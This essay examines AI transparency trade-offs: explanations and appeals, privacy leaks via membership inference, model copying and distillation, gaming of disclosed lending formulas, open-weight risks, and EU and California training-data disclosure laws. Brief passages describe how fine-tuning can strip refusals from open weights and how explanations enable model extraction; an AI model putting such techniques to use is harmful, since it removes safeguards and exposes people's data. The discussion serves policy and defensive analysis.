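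In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people judged a loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, while a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement. An explanation is therefore a poor substitute for an appeal, even if the only aim is to make people feel fairly treated. A bank could also create that feeling with a well-written letter, without treating people fairly.

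The best evidence about real consequences comes from credit records, which people have had a right to see for decades. In a study for Congress published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people go through their credit reports with an adviser. 262 people found and disputed a possible error that mattered, and 206 got at least one report changed. The corrections changed the credit scores of 129 people. They moved 52 of them, about one in 20 of all participants, into a better risk category, where they could get cheaper credit. People without expert help would probably do less well.

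Information can also change what people do. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) describes an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, some of whom received messages that their credit score was available to view. Those borrowers made fewer late payments, and their scores rose slightly. The messages concerned the score, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the effect of explaining a refusal.

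In both cases people got something they could act on, either a record they could dispute or a number they could improve. This suggests that Colorado's right to see and correct data will help people more than a letter that gives only "employment status" as the reason. None of these studies followed refused applicants through an appeal to see whether an explanation helped them win, which is the most important test of the GDPR right.

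### An explanation owed in its own right

Even if such a test found that explanations made no difference to appeals, many people would still think the bank owed the applicant a reason. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes three grounds for wanting one. An explanation can help people act, it can let others judge whether the basis for a decision is acceptable, and it can be good in itself because it treats a person as someone who deserves an answer. Experiments can test the first two grounds, but the third can hold even if explanations don't improve outcomes.

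The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a related argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). People can't easily leave institutions such as employers, courts and the credit system. To protect their interests there, they need to understand the rules well enough to plan ahead and to object when someone misapplies them. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy. This ability matters even if many people never use it, just as a right to a lawyer is worth having for defendants who would have lost anyway.

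One objection to explanations is that they don't give people the justification they want. If a bank tells an applicant it refused her because she has no permanent job, she learns what caused the refusal, but not why the bank is entitled to treat jobs that way. Still, she can hardly ask the bank to justify its rule without knowing what it is.

A harder problem is that requiring explanations may make decisions less accurate. If explaining decisions meant using a model that wrongly refused ten more people in every thousand, those ten would have a complaint too, and an appeal to dignity doesn't settle how many such refusals are too many. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a patient who would gladly take an accurate diagnosis without an explanation, which suggests that people would sometimes give up the explanation. The argument from dignity is therefore strongest where explaining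 decisions reduces accuracy only a little, or where the person had no choice about being judged.

Courts and employers have to give reasons for their decisions, and a person harmed by a false reason can complain about it. The same should apply to a bank's model, even though, as critics also point out, people often can't give the true reasons for their own decisions and are still allowed to make them. If the bank owes the applicant an explanation out of respect, a false one doesn't meet that obligation, even if it convinces and satisfies her. On this view, the credit agency wronged CK by sending her a flattering profile that wasn't the one used to refuse her, and would have wronged her even if she had never wanted the phone.

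## What does each kind of openness cost?

A bank that owes its applicants an explanation still has to consider what the explanation gives away. Openness can expose the people in the training data, help competitors copy a model, teach applicants to game it, and help others misuse it. The size of each cost depends on what the developer opens. (Choosing a model that people can read may also cost some accuracy, though the loss varies widely between datasets.)

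### People in the training data

Publishing the training data exposes people most directly. The CommonPool audit estimated that the dataset links to at least 136,000 résumés of identifiable people. Removing names only partly solves the problem. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) note in *Implementing Responsible AI* that people can sometimes re-identify individuals in anonymised data using other sources. For example, the only 61-year-old beekeeper in a village is easy to recognise in the bank's records, even without a name.

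Explanations can also expose people, even if the data stay secret. In a *membership inference attack*, a stranger uses a model's answers to try to find out whether someone else's record was in its training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the data also learns that he has HIV.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested how much explanations help an attacker work out which records a model was trained on. They trained neural networks on six datasets and tried to tell the training records from an equal number left out, so guessing would be right half the time. With gradient explanations, which measure how strongly each input affects the answer, they beat guessing on two of the datasets, which covered shoppers' purchases and hospital stays in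 Texas.

Both of those networks had memorised much of their training data. The one for hospital stays was right on 98 percent of its training records but only 52 percent of new ones. A network tends to make more confident predictions on records it has memorised, and its explanations reflect this. The attack failed on census records, where the network was right on 85 percent of both training and new records. It also failed on photographs, because gradients vary so much between pictures. A developer can therefore reduce this leak by keeping the model from memorising, which is already good practice.

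The explanation also gave no further help to an attacker who could already see the probability the model assigned to every possible answer. It matters more when an organisation otherwise gives only a yes or a no, as most banks do. Published weights are probably riskier than explanations or predictions, because anyone who has them can calculate the model's confidence on any record.

The leak is much larger when the explanation consists of training examples. If the bank explained a refusal by showing the applicant the past borrowers who most influenced her score, it would give her other people's loan records. Another problem, which Shokri and colleagues measured, is that a record often strongly influences its own prediction. The table gives the share of training records that appeared in their own explanations, for models trained on about 2,000 records each.

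| Training data | One example shown | Five examples shown |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic patients | 33% | 63% |
| Census records | 10% | 21% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% |

Unusual people were often the most exposed. With five examples, the explanations revealed every patient under ten. Children made up only 0.2 percent of the data, or about four in each training set, so the exact rate is unreliable, but a model has few similar cases to learn from when a case is unusual. In the census data, however, the explanations revealed Black people less often than average and hardly ever revealed people under 20, probably because their incomes were easier for the model to predict.

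Other explanation methods leak private information in other ways. *DeepLeak* (2026) reviews research in which attackers inferred a person's race or gender from an explanation, or reconstructed inputs from their Shapley values. Counterfactual explanations also carry privacy risks.

### What protection costs

LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's answers on altered copies of a case, seems safer. Shokri and colleagues did no better than guessing when they used its explanations. But they tested only 1,000 training records at a time because LIME is slow, and at that size the gradient attack failed on the shopping data too. They also suspect that LIME protects people because of a flaw in its explanations. The altered copies are often unlike any real case, so the explanation may reveal little about how the model treats the records it has memorised.

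The main technical remedy is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the data, the model or its answers so that no single record makes much difference. Formally, for any result R,

P(R with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(R without her record)

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.5, including her record makes any result at most 1.65 times as likely. When the result is a simple count, noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough, which in this case is 2.

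Suppose the bank uses this method to publish its repayment rates. Two of its ten past borrowers with neither a job nor savings repaid, so noise of 2 could turn their rate of 20 percent into 0 or 40. In a group of 1,000 borrowers of whom 800 repaid, the same noise would turn 80 percent into 79.8 or 80.2. This fits the general pattern Sanderson and colleagues describe, in which differential privacy usually reduces a model's overall accuracy only slightly but can reduce it much more for under-represented groups, which may also have the most to fear from a leak.

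For explanations by example, the simplest remedy is to describe a typical case instead of a real one. The bank could write that "most past borrowers without a job or savings didn't repay". But the applicant then couldn't check whether those borrowers resembled her.

### Copying a model

A developer that publishes a model's weights has usually accepted that others will have a copy of the model. Explanations can reveal a model that its owner meant to keep private, because they describe what would have happened in other cases as well as the one being scored. If a bank's letter tells an applicant that she scored 50 and that her job added 30 of those points, a competitor who sees the letter learns that someone like her without a job would score 20.

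The more inputs a model has, the more queries an explanation saves a competitor who wants to copy it. If a score is the sum of 20 weighted facts and a constant, a competitor who sees only scores needs at least 21 of them to work out the formula. With a gradient explanation, one case is enough, because the explanation lists all 20 weights and the constant can then be calculated from the score. Large networks are much harder to copy, but explanations still help. Shokri and colleagues cite Milli and colleagues (2019), who reconstructed models from gradient explanations, and later research that did the same with counterfactual explanations.

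Shokri and colleagues also point out that people can copy a model's behaviour to some extent whenever they can use it. Explanations make copying easier, especially if a competitor can collect many of them. A bank that sends each refused applicant one letter naming the main reason reveals little, while a website that instantly explains any application, real or invented, reveals far more. A company can limit the number of requests or round off the figures, but this would also restrict an auditor who wants to test the model thoroughly.

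### Why developers hide reasoning traces

The usual way to copy a language model is *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Reasoning traces are especially useful for this because they contain the steps as well as the answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full traces. Many developers now show users only a summary.

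In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work. It prepared about 800,000 examples with its R1 reasoning model and used them to train other companies' smaller open-weight models, making those models much better at mathematics and programming. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they totaled 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 6 trillion used in the first stage of Olmo 3's training. The smaller models had already learned language and general knowledge, so this total doesn't include all the data needed to build a model from nothing. But the result shows why a company might worry about a competitor collecting its traces.

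People disagree about whether such copying is wrong. Developers argue that they paid for the research, computing and failed experiments, so a competitor shouldn't get the results for the price of a subscription. If it can, companies will have less reason to invest. The copied model may also lack the original's safeguards, since someone who distils mathematical ability has no need to distil refusals.

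Defenders of distillation reply that it is a standard technique, which developers use on their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The leading companies also learned from text that other people wrote, often without asking, so they are in an awkward position to object when others learn from their models. Distillation lowers prices and gives more people access to capable models. Learning from a competitor's product is ordinary in most industries, provided nobody breaks a contract or steals a secret.

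Both sides have a point about incentives, but neither argument shows how much a particular competitor gained by distillation. Outsiders could judge this more easily if developers published their training data, because anyone could then search it for another model's outputs.

When a developer hides a model's traces and shows only summaries, people have even less evidence of how the model reached its answers than the full traces would give them. Most of the people who lose this evidence are not the competitors the developer is worried about.

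### Gaming a known rule

Once people know how a model makes decisions, some will change their behaviour to get a better result. Published weights make this easiest, since anyone can run the model on a draft application before submitting it. A counterfactual explanation can also help, because it describes a change that would lead to a different decision. Open data are less useful for gaming, although they can still show what successful applicants had in common.

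*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the best measurement, which comes from a field experiment in Kenya. Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that decide whom to lend to partly from how applicants use their phones. The researchers weren't allowed to make loans, so they built an app that paid small rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, and the app recorded more than 1,000 facts about how each person used their phone, such as the number of calls and texts.

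Each week, the app randomly assigned every participant a challenge. In some weeks people could behave as usual, and in others they earned money for changing one thing, such as the number of texts they sent. This let the researchers estimate how hard each habit was to change. In the last phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use looked like that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner or an intelligent person.

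Some participants knew only what the app was designed to predict. Others also saw the formula and could try it out with a calculator. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) describes one challenge that paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

The researchers also compared two ways of choosing a formula. A standard one assumes that people will go on behaving as they did before. A *strategy-robust* one assumes that they will respond to it. If a formula pays β for each extra call or text, and c measures how hard that habit is to change, a change of size Δ is worth

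βΔ − ½cΔ²

to the person who makes it. The best choice is Δ = β/c, so people change most where the reward is high and the effort is low. The robust formula uses this to predict everyone's new behaviour, and then picks the weights that minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

where y is what the person should get, α is a fixed payment and x is her usual behaviour. The table applies the rule Δ = β/c to the two formulas for guessing who has a high income. Payments are in US cents, and the changes are per week for a typical person.

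| Habit | Standard formula pays | Expected change | Robust formula pays | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | +1.3 | 0.542 | +1.1 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −11.3 | −0.107 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | +1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | 0 | −0.121 | −2.1 |

Texting habits are easy to change, so the robust formula gives much less weight to the number of texts people send. It still uses that number, because an input that takes some effort to fake may still be informative.

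### What disclosure cost in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured the error as the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it should have paid given their real characteristics. The reported errors are averages over everything the app tried to guess.

| Formula | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23 percent. Switching to the robust formula and disclosing it raised the error by only 9.3 percent over that of the hidden standard formula, so the better design avoided more than half of the increase.

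The 9.3 percent figure could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 18 percent. Phone use also predicted people's incomes poorly to begin with, explaining only about 3 percent of the variation. Participants could win a few dollars a week, and people might try harder for a large loan. On the other hand, participants received the exact formula and a calculator, which is far more than most applicants get from a bank. A letter that names one or two reasons would probably reduce accuracy less.

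Secrecy worked in the short run. When people couldn't see the formula, they changed their behaviour in the direction it rewarded only 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent when they could. But people can work out a hidden formula. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who did this with one lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. The usual response is to retrain the model whenever people figure it out. In the researchers' simulations, retraining did nearly as well as the robust formula after about four rounds and then got worse.

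Before disclosing anything, a company can also estimate how much disclosure would increase its formulas' error. From the earlier challenges alone, the researchers predicted that disclosing the robust formulas would raise the error by 9.8 percent, very close to the actual figure. But they greatly overestimated the error of the disclosed standard formulas, so such forecasts call for some caution.

The cost can be much higher when the people who know the rule also control the records. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, cites a case in Colombia. After local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

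### When changed behaviour is an improvement

Not everyone who responds to a rule is gaming it. Suppose ten people with neither a job nor savings read that the bank scores savers higher. If they borrow money from relatives for a day to make their accounts look fuller, the model scores them at 30 instead of 20, but still only about two of them will repay. If they save for a year instead, the model gives them the same higher score, but the money may later help them through a bad month, so that three repay and the score is accurate.

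Disclosure can therefore be good for everyone when the rule rewards something that leads to the outcome. Students who know what an exam covers study it, and most of them learn something. A lender could restrict its model to inputs that affect repayment, but *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) notes that this can make predictions less accurate. The model would have to leave out how often someone charges her phone, for example, which may help predict repayment even though charging it more often wouldn't make her more likely to repay.

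Gaming may also be unfair. In Kenya, the people best at changing their behaviour found it about twice as easy as those worst at it, and people who called themselves good with technology had a small advantage. Disclosing a rule that is easy to game moves money towards such people, but secrecy isn't obviously fairer, because a hidden rule may favour people who have a friend at the bank.

Openness about some systems can help people who want to do harm. Twitter left the training code for most of its classifiers that detect rule-breaking out of its 2023 release for this reason. Developers can limit this risk by disclosing different things to different people. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that designers ask to whom a system should be transparent. A regulator, for example, could see details that are withheld from potential spammers.

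### Weights that nobody can take back

The most serious objection to publishing weights is that the developer can't undo it. A company that runs a model as an online service can correct it, watch for abuse and close a customer's account. A developer can't do any of this once people are running their own downloaded copies.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a small amount of extra training can remove most refusals, and even training for a harmless purpose can weaken them by accident. A developer should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it could do without these safeguards.

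The risk added by releasing a model's weights is hard to put into a single figure like the 23 percent in Kenya. It depends on what the model adds to what people can already get from search engines, textbooks and earlier open models. A small model that writes passable poetry adds almost no risk. The first release of a model that could help an amateur carry out a serious attack adds a great deal, and the tenth adds much less. Supporters of open weights are right that critics often ignore the alternatives people already have. But supporters can use the same argument to justify each release by pointing to the one before it, while the overall risk rises.

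Developers can reduce the risk before release but hardly at all afterwards. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, though the model will then know less about subjects such as virology. They can remove the safeguards themselves and test what the model can do without them. They can offer the model as a service for some months first and see how people misuse it.

Open code and open data raise smaller worries of this sort. Training code is of little use without a great deal of computing power. Open data can be dangerous if it includes instructions for causing harm or, as in LAION-5B, links to abuse images.

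### Is secrecy a good defence?

Companies often say they keep a system secret for security. Computer security experts have argued about this for more than a century, and most have come to distrust relying on secrecy, which they call *security by obscurity*. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) examines what AI developers can learn from that argument.

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy got hold of the whole system. Modern encryption follows his advice, so anyone can read the method and only the key is secret. The owner can replace a stolen key in a minute, but replacing a stolen method could take years.

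Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can slow an attacker down, so obscurity can be a reasonable addition to good defences. Relying on it is risky because undisclosed flaws still exist, and an attacker may find them first. Secrecy also shuts out people who would have reported the flaws and stops other developers from learning to avoid them.

The cases in which outsiders examined secret or newly opened systems mostly support this view. New York's crime lab kept its DNA program secret for years, and the function that discarded data stayed in it until one expert was allowed to examine the program. Olmo 3's open training data let Goodfire trace part of the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests to particular examples, which others could then change.

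Openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine what is released. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has noted that open code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix the problems found. LAION-5B had been public for more than a year before anyone searched it systematically for abuse images. People who benefit from open software also have little reason to pay for its upkeep.

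Security researchers who discover a flaw normally tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. Many companies pay for such reports. Private disclosure works less well for open weights, because the developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone use it, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

Kerckhoffs's advice also assumes that the designer can put all the secrecy into a key, which many AI systems don't have. If a spam filter depends on a list of suspicious words, the list is both the method and the secret, and publishing it makes the filter worse. The robust formula in Kenya comes close to what Kerckhoffs had in mind, since its designers expected everyone to know it, but it still lost some accuracy when people saw it. Secrecy may always help a rule about human behaviour somewhat, though in Kenya it helped less than one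 might infer from the 23 percent loss when a badly chosen rule was disclosed.

The lesson from computer security is a strong argument for publishing code, tests and known faults, because publication helps people fix flaws in a system's defences. It is a weaker argument for releasing the weights of a model that could itself do serious harm, because the model's dangerous abilities aren't flaws of that kind.

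### How one kind of openness changes the cost of another

These costs don't simply add up. If the bank has already published something, an explanation may have little left to give away.

| Already public | What an explanation could still reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Part of the rule, and possibly who was in the data |
| Training data | Part of the rule |
| Weights | Nothing new about the rule, but examples would still expose past borrowers |

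Published weights can partly replace explanations. If the bank publishes its formula, a consumer group can work out what would have changed the decision for any applicant, so the bank gains nothing by keeping its letters vague. Explanations can replace published weights only in a limited sense. With enough honest explanations, a consumer group can reconstruct the model, which is a problem for a bank that thought its formula was secret.

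Other combinations raise the risk. Suppose the bank publishes its loan records without names and also explains each refusal in a letter describing the most similar past borrower. Neither disclosure necessarily identifies anyone on its own, but a neighbour who recognises the borrower in the letter might find his full record in the data. An organisation that checks each disclosure separately could easily miss this risk.

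If the bank's whole rule is to approve anyone with a permanent job, a letter that accurately explains one decision reveals the entire model. A letter about a network with millions of weights describes only a small part of what it does. A full, accurate explanation tends to make a model easier to copy and game than a vague one does, so a company worried about these risks has a reason to prefer vague explanations. With a rule as simple as the bank's, though, there is little to copy, and the bank can reduce gaming by checking with the employer that the job is real.

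## Do disclosure laws and public scorecards make developers more open?

Companies can usually cite privacy, competition or security as a reason to disclose less, so the EU and California now require developers to describe their training data publicly. Researchers also publish scorecards that compare how much companies disclose. These efforts have produced many more documents, but most of those from the largest companies are too vague to act on.

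### What the EU requires and what companies may leave out

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model. The duty also applies to developers of open-weight models. Companies must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question.

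Companies state roughly how much text, audio and other data they used, list where it came from, and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. How much they must disclose about a source depends on its type.

| Source | What the company must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest | Names of smaller ones |
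| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images and so on | Who the rightsholders are |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
| Its own web crawling | Names of its crawlers, how they behave, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content | All other domains, and individual pages |
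| Its users | Whether it used their data, and from which services | How much it used |
| Other AI models | Names of models on the market, a description of any others | How much of their output it used |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of that type used in training. For a company that trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 pirated novels, at 130,000 tokens each, would total 26 billion, so the company could describe it in general terms without naming it.

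The ranges for the total amount of data are also broad. One range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a company that trained on 2 billion tokens ticks the same box as one that trained on 9 trillion.

A novelist probably can't tell from the form whether a company used her book. Her website would appear only if it was among the largest tenth of the domains the company crawled. The domain list also leaves out anything the company took from a ready-made archive such as Common Crawl. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. That answer would cover websites rather than individual books.

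The Commission had limited room to ask for more because the Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", and that protects trade secrets. Users could still learn from a properly completed form whether a company trains on their chats, and a newspaper could learn which crawler to block. The form would also show whether a developer had trained on another company's model, which is hard to establish in the dispute over distillation.

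### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these documents. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which now publishes the grades. The method splits the form into 242 questions, such as whether the company gives its name and, separately, its contact details. An answer earns 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it isn't, and important questions have a higher weight. If a form had two applicable questions with weights of 3 and 1, a company that half answered the first and fully answered the second would get (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 62.5 percent.

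Each summary gets two letter grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade depends on whether people can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it. One researcher grades each summary and another checks the grades.

By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although the duty had applied to new models since August 2025. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's document, for its Phi-4 model, scored 33 and 25 percent. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that it "follows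 all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

A high grade means that a company filled in the form well, which isn't quite the same as being open. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed data, so much of the form didn't apply. It earned a B+ and an A without having to name the rightsholders. The graders also see only the document, so they can miss a false statement if nothing else in the document contradicts it.

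By early August there were 39 summaries, and about 20 models still lacked one, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The average grade was about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The Lab found the same faults again and again:

- Many summaries were hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from the documentation for its models.
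- Google used one document for a whole family of models, even where it had trained them quite differently.
- Most companies named Common Crawl but not the version. The archive changes with each release, so nobody could work out which pages they had used.
- No company listed the domains it had crawled, although the form requires this.
- Some companies, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so website owners couldn't tell which ones to block.
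- Some answers committed the company to nothing. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries, 64 of which it had graded, and 46 models without one.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Most of the best grades went to small or non-commercial developers, such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss team behind Apertus. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness, and both of Google's got a C.

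The rise from 39 to 80 is less impressive than it looks because the share of models with a summary didn't rise. Among models that the Lab thought needed one, it was about 66 percent in August and about 63 percent at the later count. Microsoft also published 12 of the 16 summaries still awaiting a grade, some for 2023 models that didn't need one until August 2027. The Lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary, because related models may share a summary if they have the same training data. For instance, OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders can't tell whether Luna's covers both.

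### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, couldn't enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. It made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative.

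More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported. Some questions concerned security. The copyright questions went to developers that hadn't published a training data summary or hadn't answered informal enquiries, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. An incomplete or misleading reply can also lead to a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

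The maximum fine for failing to publish a proper summary is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, which is large enough to deter it if the Commission is willing to impose the fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders in late November to back full enforcement.

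Judging by the timing, the threat of enforcement seems to have mattered more than the duty to publish. Companies had to publish summaries for new models from August 2025, but the Lab found almost none in the first five months. Most of the large developers published their first summaries in the months before the AI Office could act. In early August the Lab knew of a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but its later list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Other changes over the same period, including in the number of new models and the Lab's experience in searching, may explain part of the increase.

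Getting companies to publish better summaries will be harder than getting them to publish more. The AI Office judges whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but doesn't check whether it used a particular work. The Office could still act on obvious gaps, such as the missing domain lists. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) allows for revising the form in light of experience. The Commission also promises to explore other ways for rightsholders to get the information they need, which suggests it doesn't expect the summary to be enough.

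### California's twelve items

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), has applied since January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, if developers have made them available to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that includes twelve items:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
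3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
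10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic data.

A developer can answer about half of these with little more than a yes or a no. The bill was stricter when introduced in January 2024, and Shen and colleagues trace how industry objections weakened it. Legislators replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges instead of exact numbers, and narrowed the law from AI in general to generative AI. Orr's objection that such summaries leave out the reasons for choosing the data also applies here.

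OpenAI responded in a short document that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube and Gemini. In it, Google says that the datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed, because the company tried to cover every item and explained some of its data processing. But they concluded that none of the three documents was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

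The law doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcing it. California's attorney general can probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on whether a court counted a missing document as one violation or as one per person affected. Private individuals can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something. An author harmed by the use of her book would have to show that not being told about it caused her a separate loss. If she won, she could get only restitution or a court order, so a copyright claim would usually be worth more to her.

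### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued in federal court in December 2025 to block AB 2013. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and xAI argues that publication would destroy trade secrets in how it chooses its data. It also argues that the law forces it to speak, which violates the First Amendment. The complaint calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap, and objects that the law doesn't make clear how the information would help consumers.

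The legislature justified the law by arguing that Californians can't make informed choices about AI products without knowing what data went into them. A committee also called the requirements modest.

Both sides can cite earlier court decisions. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can count as property, but that a company can't claim a taking if it gave the government data knowing they might be published. Since a 1985 decision, courts have generally let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with Elon Musk's company X against another of the state's disclosure laws, which required social media companies to report how they defined contested categories such as hate speech. AB 2013 mostly requires facts about datasets, which seems closer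 to a list of ingredients than to an opinion on a controversial subject.

xAI's trade secret argument is stronger in principle than it is against this particular law. Information that means nothing to a customer may still help a competitor. The name of an obscure set of chemistry problems, for example, might interest a rival laboratory and nobody else. But it is hard to see what a rival could copy from statements as general as OpenAI's. xAI has also published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and for a voice model. The AI Accountability Lab gave them grades of C and C+, so a company can evidently go some way towards complying with a disclosure law without giving much away.

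In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. If xAI wins on free speech grounds, other states may find it harder to require similar disclosures.

### Scoring whole companies

Researchers can also put pressure on companies without a law. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each defining what a company must disclose to get the point. Some indicators cover how the company built its main model, including its largest sources of data, its instructions to data workers and the energy it used. Others cover the model itself, including tests of its risks, or what happens after release, such as how the company enforces its rules for users.

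Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report the third edition. The method has changed each time.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers searched for the other six | 40.7 | 95 |

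Neither the rise in the average score nor the sharp fall that followed is a clean comparison between editions. If three companies score 60, 50 and 40, the average is 50. Adding a fourth that scores 10 lowers it to 40, even though no company has become more secretive. The 2025 edition added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek and replaced many of the indicators, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less.

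New entrants can't explain the whole fall, because companies scored in both years also lost points. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores somewhat. A few companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published figures for its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. Companies probably did become less open to some extent, but the index can't show how much.

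The gap between companies in the same year is better evidence, since all of them faced the same indicators. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did. A commercial developer can therefore disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. However, the three highest scorers, including IBM, all sell mainly to other companies, and they may disclose more because business customers are more likely to ask for this information before they buy.

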